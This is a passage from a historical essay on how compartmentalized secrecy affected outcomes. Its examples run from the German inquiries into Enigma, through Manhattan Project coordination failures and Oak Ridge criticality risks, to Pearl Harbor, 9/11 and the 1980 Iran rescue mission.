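Secrecy may have played a smaller part. Ghost Bombers also notes that a list of Air Ministry personnel who knew the secret went to Churchill on 15 October. It omitted Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, and the heads of Bomber Command and Coastal Command. They may still have received some of the intelligence with its source disguised, but they could not have judged it as someone who knew the source would.

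The story still persists. The Week's *Did Churchill sacrifice a city to protect a secret?* answers no, but reports that people at the top of the intelligence world had told its writer the story. It may appeal to them because it makes the rules seem stern. The written rules of 1943 forbade risky attacks on German targets, which is very different from forbidding the defense of a British city.

### What German investigators concluded

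German experts investigated Enigma many times during the war and kept concluding that it was secure. In *Search for Security*, Ratcliff examined several of the German navy's surviving inquiries and found that the investigators used flawed methods and would not seriously consider rather obvious signs that the Allies were reading Enigma. They blamed Allied agents and, above all, Allied radar. When the British found and sank the battleship *Bismarck* with Ultra's help, the Germans suspected loose talk and spies.

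According to *Did ULTRA win the Second World War?* (2020), a post on the blog Napoleon vs Wellington, one flaw in the investigations was that they never tested Enigma on real radio traffic. Investigators used artificial conditions and concentrated on the statistics of the cipher. Enigma had an enormous number of possible settings, but Bletchley's codebreakers did not have to try them all because they took advantage of repeated phrases and careless operators. A test under artificial conditions could easily leave these out.

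Allied cover worked fairly well at sea, where aircraft would "discover" a U-boat before anyone attacked it, but Meyer describes times when it did not. In early August 1943, German naval staff checked their secret U-boat meeting points and found that Allied forces had visited every one. That same month, an agent in Washington reported that the Americans were reading orders to the U-boats. The German navy considered the possibility of a broken cipher but preferred to blame radar and treason.

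The Germans also took precautions that hurt Bletchley, though they didn't know exactly what was wrong. After a British destroyer arrived at a U-boat meeting, Admiral Karl Dönitz asked for a review, which cleared Enigma. He changed the book of settings anyway, and Bletchley could not read the traffic for a time, according to *Boniface (cover name)*, an encyclopedia article. By 1944, Meyer says, the Germans were acting as if they knew the Allies could read Enigma. They sent some secret orders by cable or courier, but they thought traitors or captured documents were giving away the settings.

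Meyer doubts that the handling rules kept Enigma readable. The rules assumed that the Allies would lose the source if the enemy learned of their success. But in 1939 the Germans captured Polish papers that contained deciphered Enigma messages, and Polish officers later told them that Poland had been reading it. The Germans tightened their procedures and kept using the machine. Meyer also points out that Ultra's success doesn't prove that the rules were correct or effective.

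Compartmentalization inside the Polish codebreaking bureau seems to have helped more in this case. The bureau had tightly restricted knowledge of its Enigma work, and the officers who talked did not know how the young mathematicians had broken Enigma. Those who did know had escaped, or the Germans never questioned them. The Germans, as Meyer puts it, "were told, but not shown". Without a method to examine, they could dismiss the Polish success as the result of a few operators' mistakes. Meyer thinks a few more interrogations might have changed the outcome.

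### Did Germany's divisions hide the break?

Ratcliff argues that organization mattered more than technology. The Allies centralized their codebreaking at Bletchley, while Germany split its own among rival services that would not help one another. She thinks this division helped create the German blind spot about Enigma. Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, count six major German cipher organizations at the start of the war, with little cooperation among most of them. They also show that some of Germany's best mathematicians worked on ciphers, so the country did not lack talent.

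Meyer's study offers good evidence for her claim. After the army obtained the captured Polish papers, Wilhelm Fenner of the armed forces' high command wanted to see them. An army captain named Kempe, who disliked Fenner, kept them and told him only that they showed someone had broken Enigma. Fenner never saw the proof, and even after the war he would not say that the Poles had done it. The high command's cipher staff did not hear about the Washington agent's report either, this time because of a 1940 directive from Hitler that restricted knowledge to those who needed it.

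According to Meyer, the navy apparently never learned about the Polish success, although he records that its representatives attended some interrogations of Polish codebreakers in 1943. If the navy did not know, it had to judge the attacks on its U-boats without the best evidence that Enigma was breakable.

The divisions between the German services also helped Bletchley more directly. Because the services used different settings and coordinated poorly, they sometimes had to send the same message word for word on several networks. Once Bletchley had read one copy, its codebreakers had a crib for the others. The services also failed to agree on improvements to Enigma. The air force developed a rewirable part that could have made the machine much harder to break, but the army found it too much trouble for most of the war and the navy never used it. The air force used it wrongly, so the Allies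 solved that as well.

Still, fragmentation cannot be the whole explanation, because some Germans had strong evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. The army had the Polish decrypts. Its experts realized that reading Enigma regularly would take a special machine or a huge punch-card operation, but they doubted that the Poles had managed anything so large. The Poles had built such a machine. The navy knew about the August 1943 meetings and the agent's warning but left the question unresolved. According to Meyer, it even conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat messages for a short time in 1943, but concluded that they could do so only with captured or betrayed cipher material. A central index would have put these facts together, but the people reading it might have explained them away in the same way.

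The Germans were better at finding weaknesses in their ciphers when they assigned someone to look for them. In 1944 they told a lieutenant named Frowein to study Enigma, and within a few months he showed how to recover the settings from a crib of 50 letters. The navy ordered changes, but too late to matter. The Allies had specialist teams that regularly attacked their own side's ciphers, which may have been as important as the index.

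The Allies had divisions too. Welchman said that as late as 1944 the US Army and Navy codebreakers wanted to discuss Enigma with each other but could not do so directly, and that the British passed messages between them. GlobalSpec's *The German Enigma Cipher Machine* repeats his account in a note.

British ciphers also had weaknesses. Between 1940 and 1943, the Germans used deciphered messages to locate up to 60% of Allied convoys in the North Atlantic. The Royal Navy changed its codes reluctantly after it found out. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, Dermot Turing argues in *The Enigma Traitors* that both sides put far more effort into reading the enemy's messages than into protecting their own.

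## Duplicated work and missed discoveries

Germany's cipher experts misjudged Enigma's security partly because no single office held all the evidence. Dividing knowledge within a weapons project can cause similar problems. Two teams may unknowingly do the same work, or a team may get a fact it needs months late. People may also handle something dangerous without realizing it because those who understand the danger work elsewhere.

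These losses are hard to measure because ideas that never occurred to anyone leave no record. Witnesses are also rarely neutral. Many who complained about compartments had lost an argument with whoever ran the program, so their complaints need checking against other possible causes.

### Two groups at Columbia

In 1940, two groups at Columbia University were working on uranium. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard were trying to start a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. Harold Urey's group was looking for ways to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. Starting that fall, according to Szilard's memorandum *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), the authorities prohibited free discussion between such groups. Szilard wrote the memorandum for a talk with Vannevar Bush, director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development.

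Szilard said that he and Fermi had already made the relevant nuclear measurements, while Urey was working on separation. Because they had too little contact with Urey, he and Fermi did not realize that separated uranium-235 could make "atomic bombs of small weight". The British government pointed this out to the Americans in mid-1941, and Szilard thought Washington might otherwise never have found out. He credited a few British physicists who, he believed, had been free to discuss both the measurements and separation.

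If he was right, this was a very serious gap. A bomb that needed tons of uranium would hardly fit in an aircraft, so much of the case for building one rested on the prospect that it could be small.

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum estimating that about a kilogram of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. Their figure was much too low, but it led to a British committee, which concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

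The date of the memorandum weakens Szilard's argument, though. Frisch and Peierls wrote it about half a year before the restrictions he describes. The Columbia groups could talk to each other until those restrictions began, and they had not reached the same conclusion by then. British scientists were also less free than he supposed. Officials classed Frisch and Peierls as enemy aliens and at first kept them off the committee that their memorandum had prompted.

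Secrecy probably did slow the news once it reached the United States. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American government's Uranium Committee, put the British reports in his safe without showing them to the other members. The physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this when he came over from Britain in August 1941. The restrictions at Columbia may explain part of the delay between the fall of 1940 and the middle of 1941, and Briggs's withholding of the reports may explain a few more weeks. Neither can explain why the Americans missed the idea in the first place.

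Szilard also claimed that compartments were still holding back better ways of separating uranium. He called the two main processes at Oak Ridge "clumsy" and thought that scientists who knew the basic facts would probably have invented something faster and cheaper. He reasoned that it is safest to inform many people because nobody can tell in advance who will have the idea. He admitted that he could not name any invention the project had lost. He wrote that such losses would become clear if the government lifted the restrictions and new inventions followed, or if Germany turned out to have a vastly better process.

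Germany had no such process, and the Oak Ridge plants did better than Szilard expected. He doubted that the gaseous diffusion plant, which pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers, had more than an even chance of working. According to the official history of the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, the plant was exceeding its design estimates even before it reached full operation in August 1945.

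The gas centrifuge was a better method than gaseous diffusion and eventually replaced it, but secrecy had not hidden the idea. The Naval Research Laboratory gave Columbia and the University of Virginia contracts for centrifuge research, according to Ahern (2003), an archivist who studied the Navy's wartime uranium work.

Szilard had his own reasons to be angry, since the Chicago laboratory, where he worked by 1942, did not support his proposal to cool the big plutonium reactors with liquid bismuth. Most of the delays he quantified also had little to do with compartmentalization. He counted four months lost to an unsuitable engineering contractor and five to a decision to build an experimental reactor in Tennessee instead of near Chicago.

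Szilard's most convincing example is what the Chicago scientists called the "question-answer" game. Asked only for a safe distance between neighboring reactors at Hanford, they made the most pessimistic assumptions they could and answered ten miles. If they had been asked to deal with the whole problem, he wrote, they would have weighed safety against labor, materials and time, and given a very different answer. Du Pont, which was building the plant, sent blueprints to Chicago, but the scientists could not tell from them whether the design would work.

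Du Pont's caution may have been more useful than Szilard acknowledged. *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1992), a Los Alamos training manual, reprints a history by Hugh Paxton. He explains that engineers had to design the plants before anyone could test how much plutonium or enriched uranium could safely be brought together. The generous design of Hanford's fuel processing plant let its operators run it conservatively until they had those figures. Paxton adds that everything in the wartime program worked, including the reactors, which Szilard had given roughly even odds of working.

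Secrecy also restricted which companies could help. Urey's group believed it could produce heavy water with a third or a quarter of the coal that du Pont's process needed, but officials refused to let the scientists discuss the method with another chemical firm. Some people defended the refusal as a way to keep heavy water secret. Szilard suspected that du Pont was using its influence to keep competitors out, so secrecy may have been only an excuse.

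His broader view that the scientists were too far apart has official support. David Hawkins wrote in his 1946 history of Los Alamos, quoted in Los Alamos Science (1983), that even early work on the bomb's nuclear specifications suffered seriously from the lack of an organization in one place. Oppenheimer's open colloquium was one answer to that problem, but it did not help the scientists at Chicago or Oak Ridge.

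### The Navy's steam columns

The Navy's uranium work is a firmer example of delay, because the Army eventually copied a method it had passed over. Ross Gunn, a physicist at the Naval Research Laboratory, wanted a nuclear engine that would let submarines stay underwater without needing oxygen. In March 1939, he obtained $1,500 to begin research, months before President Roosevelt received Albert Einstein's letter about the bomb.

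Philip Abelson, a physicist who joined this work, found a simple way to enrich uranium, called liquid thermal diffusion. His apparatus consisted of three concentric pipes, with steam in the middle, cooling water on the outside and liquid uranium hexafluoride in a narrow gap between the hot and cold walls. The lighter uranium-235 moved toward the hot wall and rose, so enriched material collected at the top. The apparatus had few parts that could fail. Its main drawback was that it used an enormous amount of steam for a small degree of enrichment.

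By the spring of 1944, Groves badly needed enriched uranium, and both of his main separation plants were in trouble. According to OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, a US Energy Department history, he was not up to date on the Navy's thermal diffusion work when Oppenheimer wrote to him about it in late April. Abelson was then building a 100-column plant at the Philadelphia Navy Yard. Oppenheimer suggested that its slightly enriched uranium could feed the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge. Groves sent a group to Philadelphia and then ordered a plant with 2,142 columns.

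Oppenheimer got his information partly from old reports and partly from William Parsons, a Navy captain at Los Alamos who linked the two projects. The way Parsons received the information shows how little ordinary contact the projects had. In the Nuclear Museum's *Philip Abelson’s Interview (2002)*, Abelson recalls being told to take a summary of his work to the balcony of the Warner Theatre at eight in the evening, where a man, who turned out to be Parsons, would approach him and identify himself.

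Groves may have been out of date, but he already knew about the method. The Uranium Committee had evaluated it in 1940. Bush and his deputy, James Conant, received reports on it in the summer of 1942 and decided that it would take too long to contribute much. Groves himself visited Abelson's laboratory on 10 December 1942. He judged the research "most competent" but "extremely limited", and he thought the process needed too much steam. (Ahern also writes that the two projects had no contact between September 1942 and April 1943, which does not fit his own account of this visit.)

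After reviewing the Navy's work again in early 1943, the Army's reviewers recommended expanding it but not replacing gaseous diffusion, which scientists understood better in theory. A report that September called the Navy process "extraordinarily attractive" for its simplicity and proposed making it part of the Army program. A week later the project's scientific committee refused any expansion that would draw staff away from its other work.

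The reviewers had mainly compared thermal diffusion with the other processes as a way to do all of the uranium enrichment. In 1944 Oppenheimer saw that it could be useful for the first step alone. This was harder to see earlier because the Manhattan District deliberately kept its separation processes independent. Nobody knew which process would work, so the District originally required gaseous diffusion to produce highly enriched uranium without help from the others. Officials did not decide to integrate the gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic plants until 16 March 1945. The District duplicated work in case a process failed, and freer communication would not have removed that reason.

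In October 1943 Groves also refused to supply the Navy with more uranium hexafluoride "for an indefinite period", though Abelson had devised the method for making it in quantity and the Navy had shared that method. The following month the Army told the War Production Board to withhold the material, and Gunn said it took months to get the order reversed. He also complained that information went only one way. After the war he accused the Army of prolonging it by many months.

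Ahern, who is generally sympathetic to Gunn, does not think politics or incompetence was the main cause. The Army wanted a bomb and did not want to lose scarce people and materials to the Navy's goal of building an engine. He notes that the Navy did not treat its own work as a contribution to a weapon until 1943.

The sources disagree about how quickly the Army built its copy. According to the Energy Department history, the contractor had ninety days from 27 September 1944. Ahern writes that the Army broke ground on 6 July and finished the first columns by 15 September, 71 days later. In the Nuclear Museum's *The S-50 Plant*, the historian Ray Smith says Groves asked for the plant in ninety days, then shortened the deadline to eighty when the contractor said ninety was impossible.

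The September starting date is probably a mistake. Groves went to collect the Navy's blueprints on 26 June, and ninety days after that is 24 September. Workers were already conditioning the equipment at Oak Ridge on 10 September. Ahern's 71 days covers only the first columns, so the full plant must have taken longer.

The plant helped, but perhaps not by much. Abelson later said it had shortened the war by about seven days, and his 1946 summary attributed an estimate of at least eight days to Army officials. Gunn claimed that it raised national production of bomb uranium by 20%. After the war, he and a retired admiral, Harold Bowen, argued over whether adopting the Navy's method had advanced the Army's program by one year or two, but both had supported the Navy's research from the start.

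An earlier start would have had limited benefit for the Army, because in the spring of 1944 the electromagnetic plant was its only large separation plant that was running and could use the feed. Better communication could have helped most in the seven months between the committee's refusal in September 1943 and Oppenheimer's letter. The committee had considered its refusal carefully, but isolation made it less likely that anyone would reconsider as Abelson's plant progressed and the Army's own plants ran into difficulty.

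Isolation caused a more dangerous problem in Philadelphia. In early September 1944, a cylinder holding 600 pounds of uranium hexafluoride exploded at the Navy's plant, killing two men and injuring others, including soldiers whom Groves had sent there to train. Investigators blamed the tank's design and the Army's lack of cooperation. The Navy had wanted seamless nickel tubes, but the Army had taken all the facilities for making them.

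When Gunn asked an Army representative how he had reached his conclusions on safety, the man said he had orders not to disclose the basis of his calculations. Gunn complained that the Navy would have to assume the Army's figures were infallible, an assumption he was "not ready to make."

### Enriched uranium and water

Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below* describes a similar problem at Oak Ridge. Staff there were having trouble measuring how much uranium-235 their samples contained, and written instructions from Los Alamos had not helped. Emilio Segrè insisted on going in person, over the Army's objections. At the plant, he saw people wheeling a large bottle of uranium nitrate solution and asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was enriched. When they said they would, he asked whether it might explode.

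The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed. Feynman remembered the figure as about 20 kilograms, and the plant would never have that much in one place. But the officers did not know that a much smaller amount can sustain a chain reaction in a water solution than in dry metal. Splitting uranium atoms releases fast neutrons, and the hydrogen in water slows them down, which makes them far better at splitting uranium-235. Such a reaction could release enough radiation to kill the people nearby, though it would be unlikely to explode like a bomb.

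Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to inspect the whole Oak Ridge plant while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much material could safely be kept together. Robert Christy's group worked on material in solution and Feynman's on dry powder. Christy caught pneumonia, so Feynman flew to Oak Ridge with both sets of results. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed large numbers of boxes in one room, but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall. Neutrons could pass through the wall, so setting a safe limit for each room separately was not enough.

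A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the plant's staff what to do without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that people could not obey safety rules unless they understood the reasons for them. He added, in a sentence Oppenheimer had given him for such a moment, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety otherwise. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

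Feynman then explained that the staff should keep containers apart and add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to solutions. Staff at Oak Ridge set up small groups to make their own calculations, and engineers began redesigning the plants. A few months later, the engineers showed him a design intended to stay safe if any one valve stuck. He pointed at a symbol on the blueprints that he thought might be a valve and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found a real problem.

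Feynman told these stories about thirty years after the war, and he liked a good story. The published text is also loose with numbers, giving the decimal expansion of 1/243 as that of 1/273. We have only his word for the conversation with the colonel, but other sources support the outline. The Nuclear Museum confirms that Segrè's group measured the enrichment of uranium samples. *How a 26 Year Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge*, on the local visitor site Explore Oak Ridge, places the trip in 1944 at the electromagnetic plant. According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, Oak Ridge was producing highly enriched uranium compounds in kilogram quantities by late that year, so the danger was close.

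The same plant later had the kind of accident Segrè feared. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* records that on 16 June 1958, wash water entered a uranium nitrate solution and a chain reaction began with 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235 in 56 liters of water. That is an eighth of the amount the Army reportedly considered dangerous. Feynman said that water cuts the amount needed for a chain reaction to less than a hundredth. The accident neither proves nor rules out that figure, because it did not test the smallest amount that would react.

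Secrecy was only part of the reason the Oak Ridge staff knew so little. Paxton explains that the plants' designers had no measurements to work from, because nobody could do the experiments until there was enough enriched uranium and plutonium. An open project would have lacked those measurements too. But Los Alamos physicists already understood how water affects neutrons and could estimate safe limits once someone asked. The Oak Ridge staff did not know to ask, and the Army's policy kept away the people who could have told them. Compartmentalization was much more to blame here than at Columbia.

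Paxton's later advice on safety agrees with Feynman's. In a 1972 Los Alamos report, which Schlesser also reprints, he warned that detailed rules set from far away make workers less alert because they assume someone else is looking after them. He wanted the supervisors closest to an operation to be responsible for its safety.

Understanding the physics isn't enough to keep workers safe, however; they also need rules. Louis Slotin, an expert who had advised Oak Ridge on its experiments, died after reflecting material slipped into place around a ball of plutonium at Los Alamos. Roy Reider, another contributor to the manual, described a series of explosions at his laboratory that killed six employees, and said the most common failing was a lack of proper operating procedures.

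Officials did learn to bring in people from other sites. In August 1946, when they were considering producing more highly enriched uranium at the gaseous diffusion plant, they appointed a safety committee that included Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos. The plant's staff described how they would respond to every emergency they could think of, including a sustained chain reaction, which had not yet happened there.

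Feynman also thought that people worked more slowly when they didn't know what their work was for. At Los Alamos he took over a group of young soldiers who ran punch-card machines for bomb calculations without knowing what the numbers meant. They had completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them the purpose, they finished nine in three months. They also worked out how to correct an error by recalculating about ten cards around it while the full deck of 50 kept running.

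That is nine times as fast, but other things changed besides the lecture. The group's previous leader had become so absorbed in making a machine calculate mathematical tables that he had stopped supervising anyone. Feynman replaced him, and the group also learned to run several problems at once. Still, the soldiers' shortcut depended on noticing how an error spread through a calculation. They probably wouldn't have invented it if they had kept strictly to their own tasks, as Groves wanted.

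### The A-12 and the other stealth programs

The lawsuit over the A-12 Avenger II raised the same question of whether one secret team had something another needed. In 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop this stealth attack aircraft for its carriers at a fixed price of $4.8 billion. The aircraft's shape and materials were meant to make it hard to detect by radar. The work fell behind schedule, and the companies said they could not finish it for the agreed price. In January 1991 the Navy canceled the contract, declared the companies in default and demanded that they return about $1.35 billion.

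The companies blamed compartments for at least part of the failure. The Air Force already had two stealth aircraft, the F-117A attack plane and the B-2 bomber, which other firms had built under some of the government's tightest secrecy. The companies said the government had withheld knowledge they needed from these programs. American contract law recognizes this as a "superior knowledge" claim, which may excuse a contractor's failure to perform if the government withheld vital information that the contractor could not get elsewhere.

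To decide the claim, a court would have had to learn what people in the Air Force programs knew, what the A-12 engineers knew and whether the difference mattered. Lawyers began to question witnesses under special restrictions, but military secrets still came out. The Air Force warned that continuing would put more secrets at risk. The trial judge agreed, stopped the inquiry and decided that the court could not safely try the question.

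The lower courts then had to decide whether the government could collect its money while the companies could not present their defense. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the government could not. It ruled that when secrecy prevents a court from considering a contractor's plausible defense, the court should leave both sides where they were when the lawsuit began. The companies could keep the $1.35 billion, but they could not recover the further costs they claimed. The Court reasoned that both sides had known they were contracting for secret technology and had therefore accepted the risk that a judge might be unable to settle a dispute over it.

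The ruling did not establish that the government had withheld anything useful. The companies had a strong financial reason to claim that it had, and the government had an equally strong reason to deny it. Designing a new stealth aircraft for carriers at a fixed price was also risky even with good information. General Dynamics and Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, settled with the government in 2014 by providing $400 million in goods and credits.

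Compartments may therefore have caused a large share of this loss or none of it. Secrecy may have deprived the engineers of information, and it also kept the courts from finding out whether it had. In the Manhattan Project cases, officials later released enough records for historians to compare the complaints with what other people knew at the time. To learn from a failed compartmented program, someone with access to both sides has to make that comparison.

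### Secret patents and later inventions

Accounts of single cases like these depend heavily on what people remember and whom they blame. The economist Daniel Gross measured the harm from secrecy across many more inventions in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). During the Second World War, the US Patent Office put more than 11,000 patent applications under secrecy orders. An order stopped examination of the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention or apply for a patent abroad. Officials used these orders most in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and canceled nearly all of them together at the end of the war.

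Gross compared changes in patenting between firms and technical fields with many applications under secrecy orders and those with few. He found that inventors and firms moved their patenting away from the fields where they had received orders. The shift lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after the orders ended. Secrecy also reduced both the commercial use of the inventions and later invention that built on them.

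Officials chose inventions with military uses for the orders rather than choosing at random, and demand for some of those inventions would have fallen in peacetime anyway. This makes the effect of the orders harder to isolate. Gross's comparison is still better evidence than Szilard's guess about methods that nobody had invented, because it is based on what inventors did after the restrictions ended.

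Patent orders also differ from compartments inside a project. They kept an invention from the public and from competitors, but the inventor still knew everything about it. An engineer at Oak Ridge could lack facts needed for the job, and patent records would not show that kind of loss. Gross also found that the orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended. The government could not hide an invention from an enemy this way without also hiding it from firms that might have built on it.

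## Missed warnings and weakened oversight

The government mostly lost time, money and inventions by dividing laboratories and keeping patents secret. Compartments can also let a danger go unnoticed, because the facts that would reveal it are spread among people who never compare them. And they can hide a program's mistakes from the people whose job is to catch them. Official inquiries examined both problems after several well-known failures. The investigators could usually combine information from different compartments, which the people involved could not. But they also knew how events had turned out, which makes almost any warning look clearer than it was at the time.

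### Magic and Pearl Harbor

In 1941, US Army and Navy codebreakers were reading messages between Tokyo and Japanese diplomats abroad. They called this intelligence Magic and guarded it for the same reason the British guarded Ultra. Only a few senior officials in Washington received it regularly. Couriers brought them the translations in locked pouches, waited while they read, and took the papers away. Unlike the staff at Bletchley, who had a card index, few recipients could therefore compare a new message with one from a month earlier.

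Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. A joint committee of Congress published its report on the attack in July 1946. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study by the CIA's predecessor, the Central Intelligence Group, sets out the committee's conclusions about intelligence.

Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet and General Walter Short commanded the Army in Hawaii. The War Department sent Short no Magic because it doubted the Army's codes were secure enough to carry it. The Navy occasionally sent Kimmel some Magic as paraphrases or estimates.

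Neither man learned that Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships were berthed in the harbor. In a message of 15 November, which the codebreakers translated on 3 December, Tokyo asked for these reports at irregular times but at least twice a week. It also told the consulate to take extra care to keep them secret.

The committee found that these messages showed a particular interest in the base, though it did not conclude that they amounted to a plan for bombing the harbor. It found that intelligence officers in Washington should have recognized this interest and told the commanders. The committee thought it was reasonable not to send out all of Magic, but said the relevant parts should have reached Hawaii as operational estimates. These would have been sanitized reports, similar to those Allied commanders later wrote from Ultra.

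The officers who should have written the estimates had full access to Magic, so compartmentalization did not keep the harbor messages from them. According to the committee, they lacked the "skill and imagination" the material required. The short distribution list made their lapse more serious because almost nobody else could have noticed what they had missed.

Kimmel and Short had much other information. Washington had sent a war warning on 27 November and later told Hawaii that Japanese consulates were destroying their codes, which military experts agreed meant war. Kimmel knew that the Japanese navy had changed its radio call signs after one month instead of the usual six. He knew that his intelligence officer had no reliable information on four Japanese aircraft carriers, but he accepted an estimate that they were probably in home waters.

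On the evening before the attack, an assistant showed Short an FBI transcript of a telephone call in which someone in Japan asked about aircraft, searchlights and ships in Hawaii. Short and his intelligence chief suggested that the assistant was "too intelligence conscious". The next morning, radar operators detected the incoming planes more than 130 miles away, but nobody acted on the detection.

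The committee concluded that the two commanders had enough information to estimate the situation correctly, even without more from Washington. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) is somewhat more lenient, concluding that the missing Magic information might have given them a greater sense of urgency and led them to guess that Hawaii was a likely target. These conclusions are compatible because a commander with enough evidence to act can still be more likely to act if he receives more.

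Other failures had little to do with who received Magic. Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, while Kimmel assumed that the Army would alert its radar, guns and fighters. They could have asked each other without revealing any codebreaking secret. Several important Magic messages, including Tokyo's first question about certain defenses of the fleet, were still untranslated on 7 December, so distributing Magic more widely would not have helped with them.

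In her 1962 book *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter objected to blaming secrecy for the missed warnings. She argued that the true signals were buried in a mass of irrelevant ones, many of which pointed to a Japanese advance into Southeast Asia or Siberia. According to Stanford University Press's page on the book, some signals were lost in this noise, bureaucracy slowed others, and security requirements "silenced" the rest.

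The harbor messages illustrate her point. Admiral Theodore Wilkinson, who had headed naval intelligence, testified that the Japanese were "meticulous seekers for every scrap of information" and were also investigating naval installations at Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila. An officer who could read everything would have seen Japanese interest in many ports, and Hawaii would have stood out much less than it does now.

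Events in the Philippines also support her argument, because they show that access to Magic did not guarantee readiness. Navy codebreakers there had their own machine for reading the Japanese diplomatic cipher, but Japanese aircraft still caught many American planes on the ground hours after the news from Hawaii had arrived.

Wohlstetter's argument does not fully excuse the narrow distribution. Picking a signal out of noise usually requires comparing many messages over time, and the courier system made that difficult even for the people on the list. The committee reasonably accepted that limiting secrets to very few officials was often necessary, but said that officials should not do this "to the point of prejudicing the work of an organization." According to an NSA history of the inquiries, the committee held both the Hawaiian commanders and the departments in Washington responsible in its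 12 findings.

### Two hijackers and two agencies

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA and the FBI each held facts that the other needed. In January 2000, the CIA tracked several suspected al-Qaeda members to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. It learned that one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa. By March it had learned that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. According to the 9/11 Commission (2004), the official inquiry into the attacks, the CIA neither put the men on a watchlist nor notified the FBI.

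That October, al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen, and FBI agents in New York took up the case. In January 2001, a source told the CIA that a leading suspect in the bombing had attended the Kuala Lumpur meeting. The CIA also knew that one of the men at the meeting had since gone to California. It did not tell the FBI agents about the meeting or this man, although they were looking for the suspect's associates.

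In June 2001, analysts from the CIA and FBI headquarters met the FBI agents investigating the *Cole* bombing and showed them photographs from Malaysia. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa but did not mention it. The analyst from FBI headquarters had NSA reports about Mihdhar, but because of their markings she could not give them to criminal investigators without permission.

Another FBI analyst, who was working at the CIA, put the facts together in late August. The government then added Mihdhar and Hazmi to a watchlist, and the FBI began a search that it did not treat as urgent. On 11 September, the two men helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

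The NSA's markings were a compartment rule, and they kept a relevant report from people who could have used it, but much of the remaining failure had other causes. No rule kept the CIA from telling the FBI about a visa. The analyst who made the connection in August already had access to the CIA's cables, but access could do little without time to read them, and in May her managers had asked her to go through them in her free time.

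Confusion about the law also contributed to the failure. In August, the analyst at FBI headquarters told an agent on the *Cole* case that he could not join the search for Mihdhar, because the rules separated intelligence work from criminal investigations. People at the FBI called this separation "the wall". The Commission concluded that she had misread the rules and that everyone involved was confused about them. Like a compartment, the wall restricted information, but it was meant to protect defendants' rights by keeping prosecutors from using intelligence methods to get around the safeguards of criminal law.

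The Commission believed the government might have found the two men if it had put more resources into the search and approached it very differently. It also acknowledged the danger of hindsight, quoting Wohlstetter's remark that a signal becomes clear only after the disaster it pointed to. Nobody knows whether finding two of the 19 hijackers would have stopped the attacks.

The 9/11 Commission criticized the "excessive compartmentation of information among agencies". Officials could be punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little, and they had few rewards for sharing well. The Commission recommended replacing this "need-to-know" culture with a "need-to-share" culture of integration.

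The 9/11 Commission proposed that intelligence officers separate the facts in a report from the sources and methods that produced them when they first create it. Officers would write the sanitized version first instead of waiting for someone to ask for it. The widest possible group could then read the facts, and anyone who needed more could ask for it over a network that recorded each request.

The 9/11 Commission did not think that sharing alone would solve the problem, and it considered labels like "information sharing" and "connecting the dots" too narrow. It found that nobody had been firmly in charge of the case, with the power to draw intelligence from every agency and assign the work. An official in charge would probably have asked the CIA and the FBI what each knew. Agencies widened access in the following years, but some large leaks came from people who had gained it.

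### The rescue mission in Iran

In the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, the people who lacked information all belonged to one task force. Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979 and took its staff hostage. The task force spent more than five months preparing a rescue in strict secrecy because the plan depended on reaching the embassy by surprise.

On the evening of 24 April 1980, eight helicopters took off from the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* for Desert One, a refueling site in the Iranian desert nearly 600 nautical miles away. Transport planes were bringing fuel and the ground troops there. The commanders needed at least six working helicopters to continue from Desert One.

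One crew abandoned its helicopter after a warning of rotor blade failure. Another turned back in a huge cloud of dust, and a third reached Desert One with a broken hydraulic pump. That left five working helicopters, so the commanders called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter struck one of the transport planes, and eight men died in the fire.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, asked six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway to investigate the mission. None of the six had taken part in it, and they could see any document and question anyone in the Department of Defense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) is the unclassified version of their findings.

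The task force should have expected the dust that surprised the pilots. By December 1979, its weather team had access to an intelligence survey that described such dust in Iran, and the weather annex to the plan eventually included a table of how often it occurred, by place and month. The pilots said nobody had told them about the dust.

For secrecy, planners kept the weather team, which belonged to the task force's intelligence section, from direct contact with the helicopter and transport crews. An intelligence officer took the forecasts to the training sites, and the forecasters heard nothing back from the crews. Pilots and forecasters normally question each other, and Holloway's group thought uncertainties most often came out in these exchanges. The officer could pass on the written forecast, but he could not be expected to know what a helicopter pilot would have asked about it.

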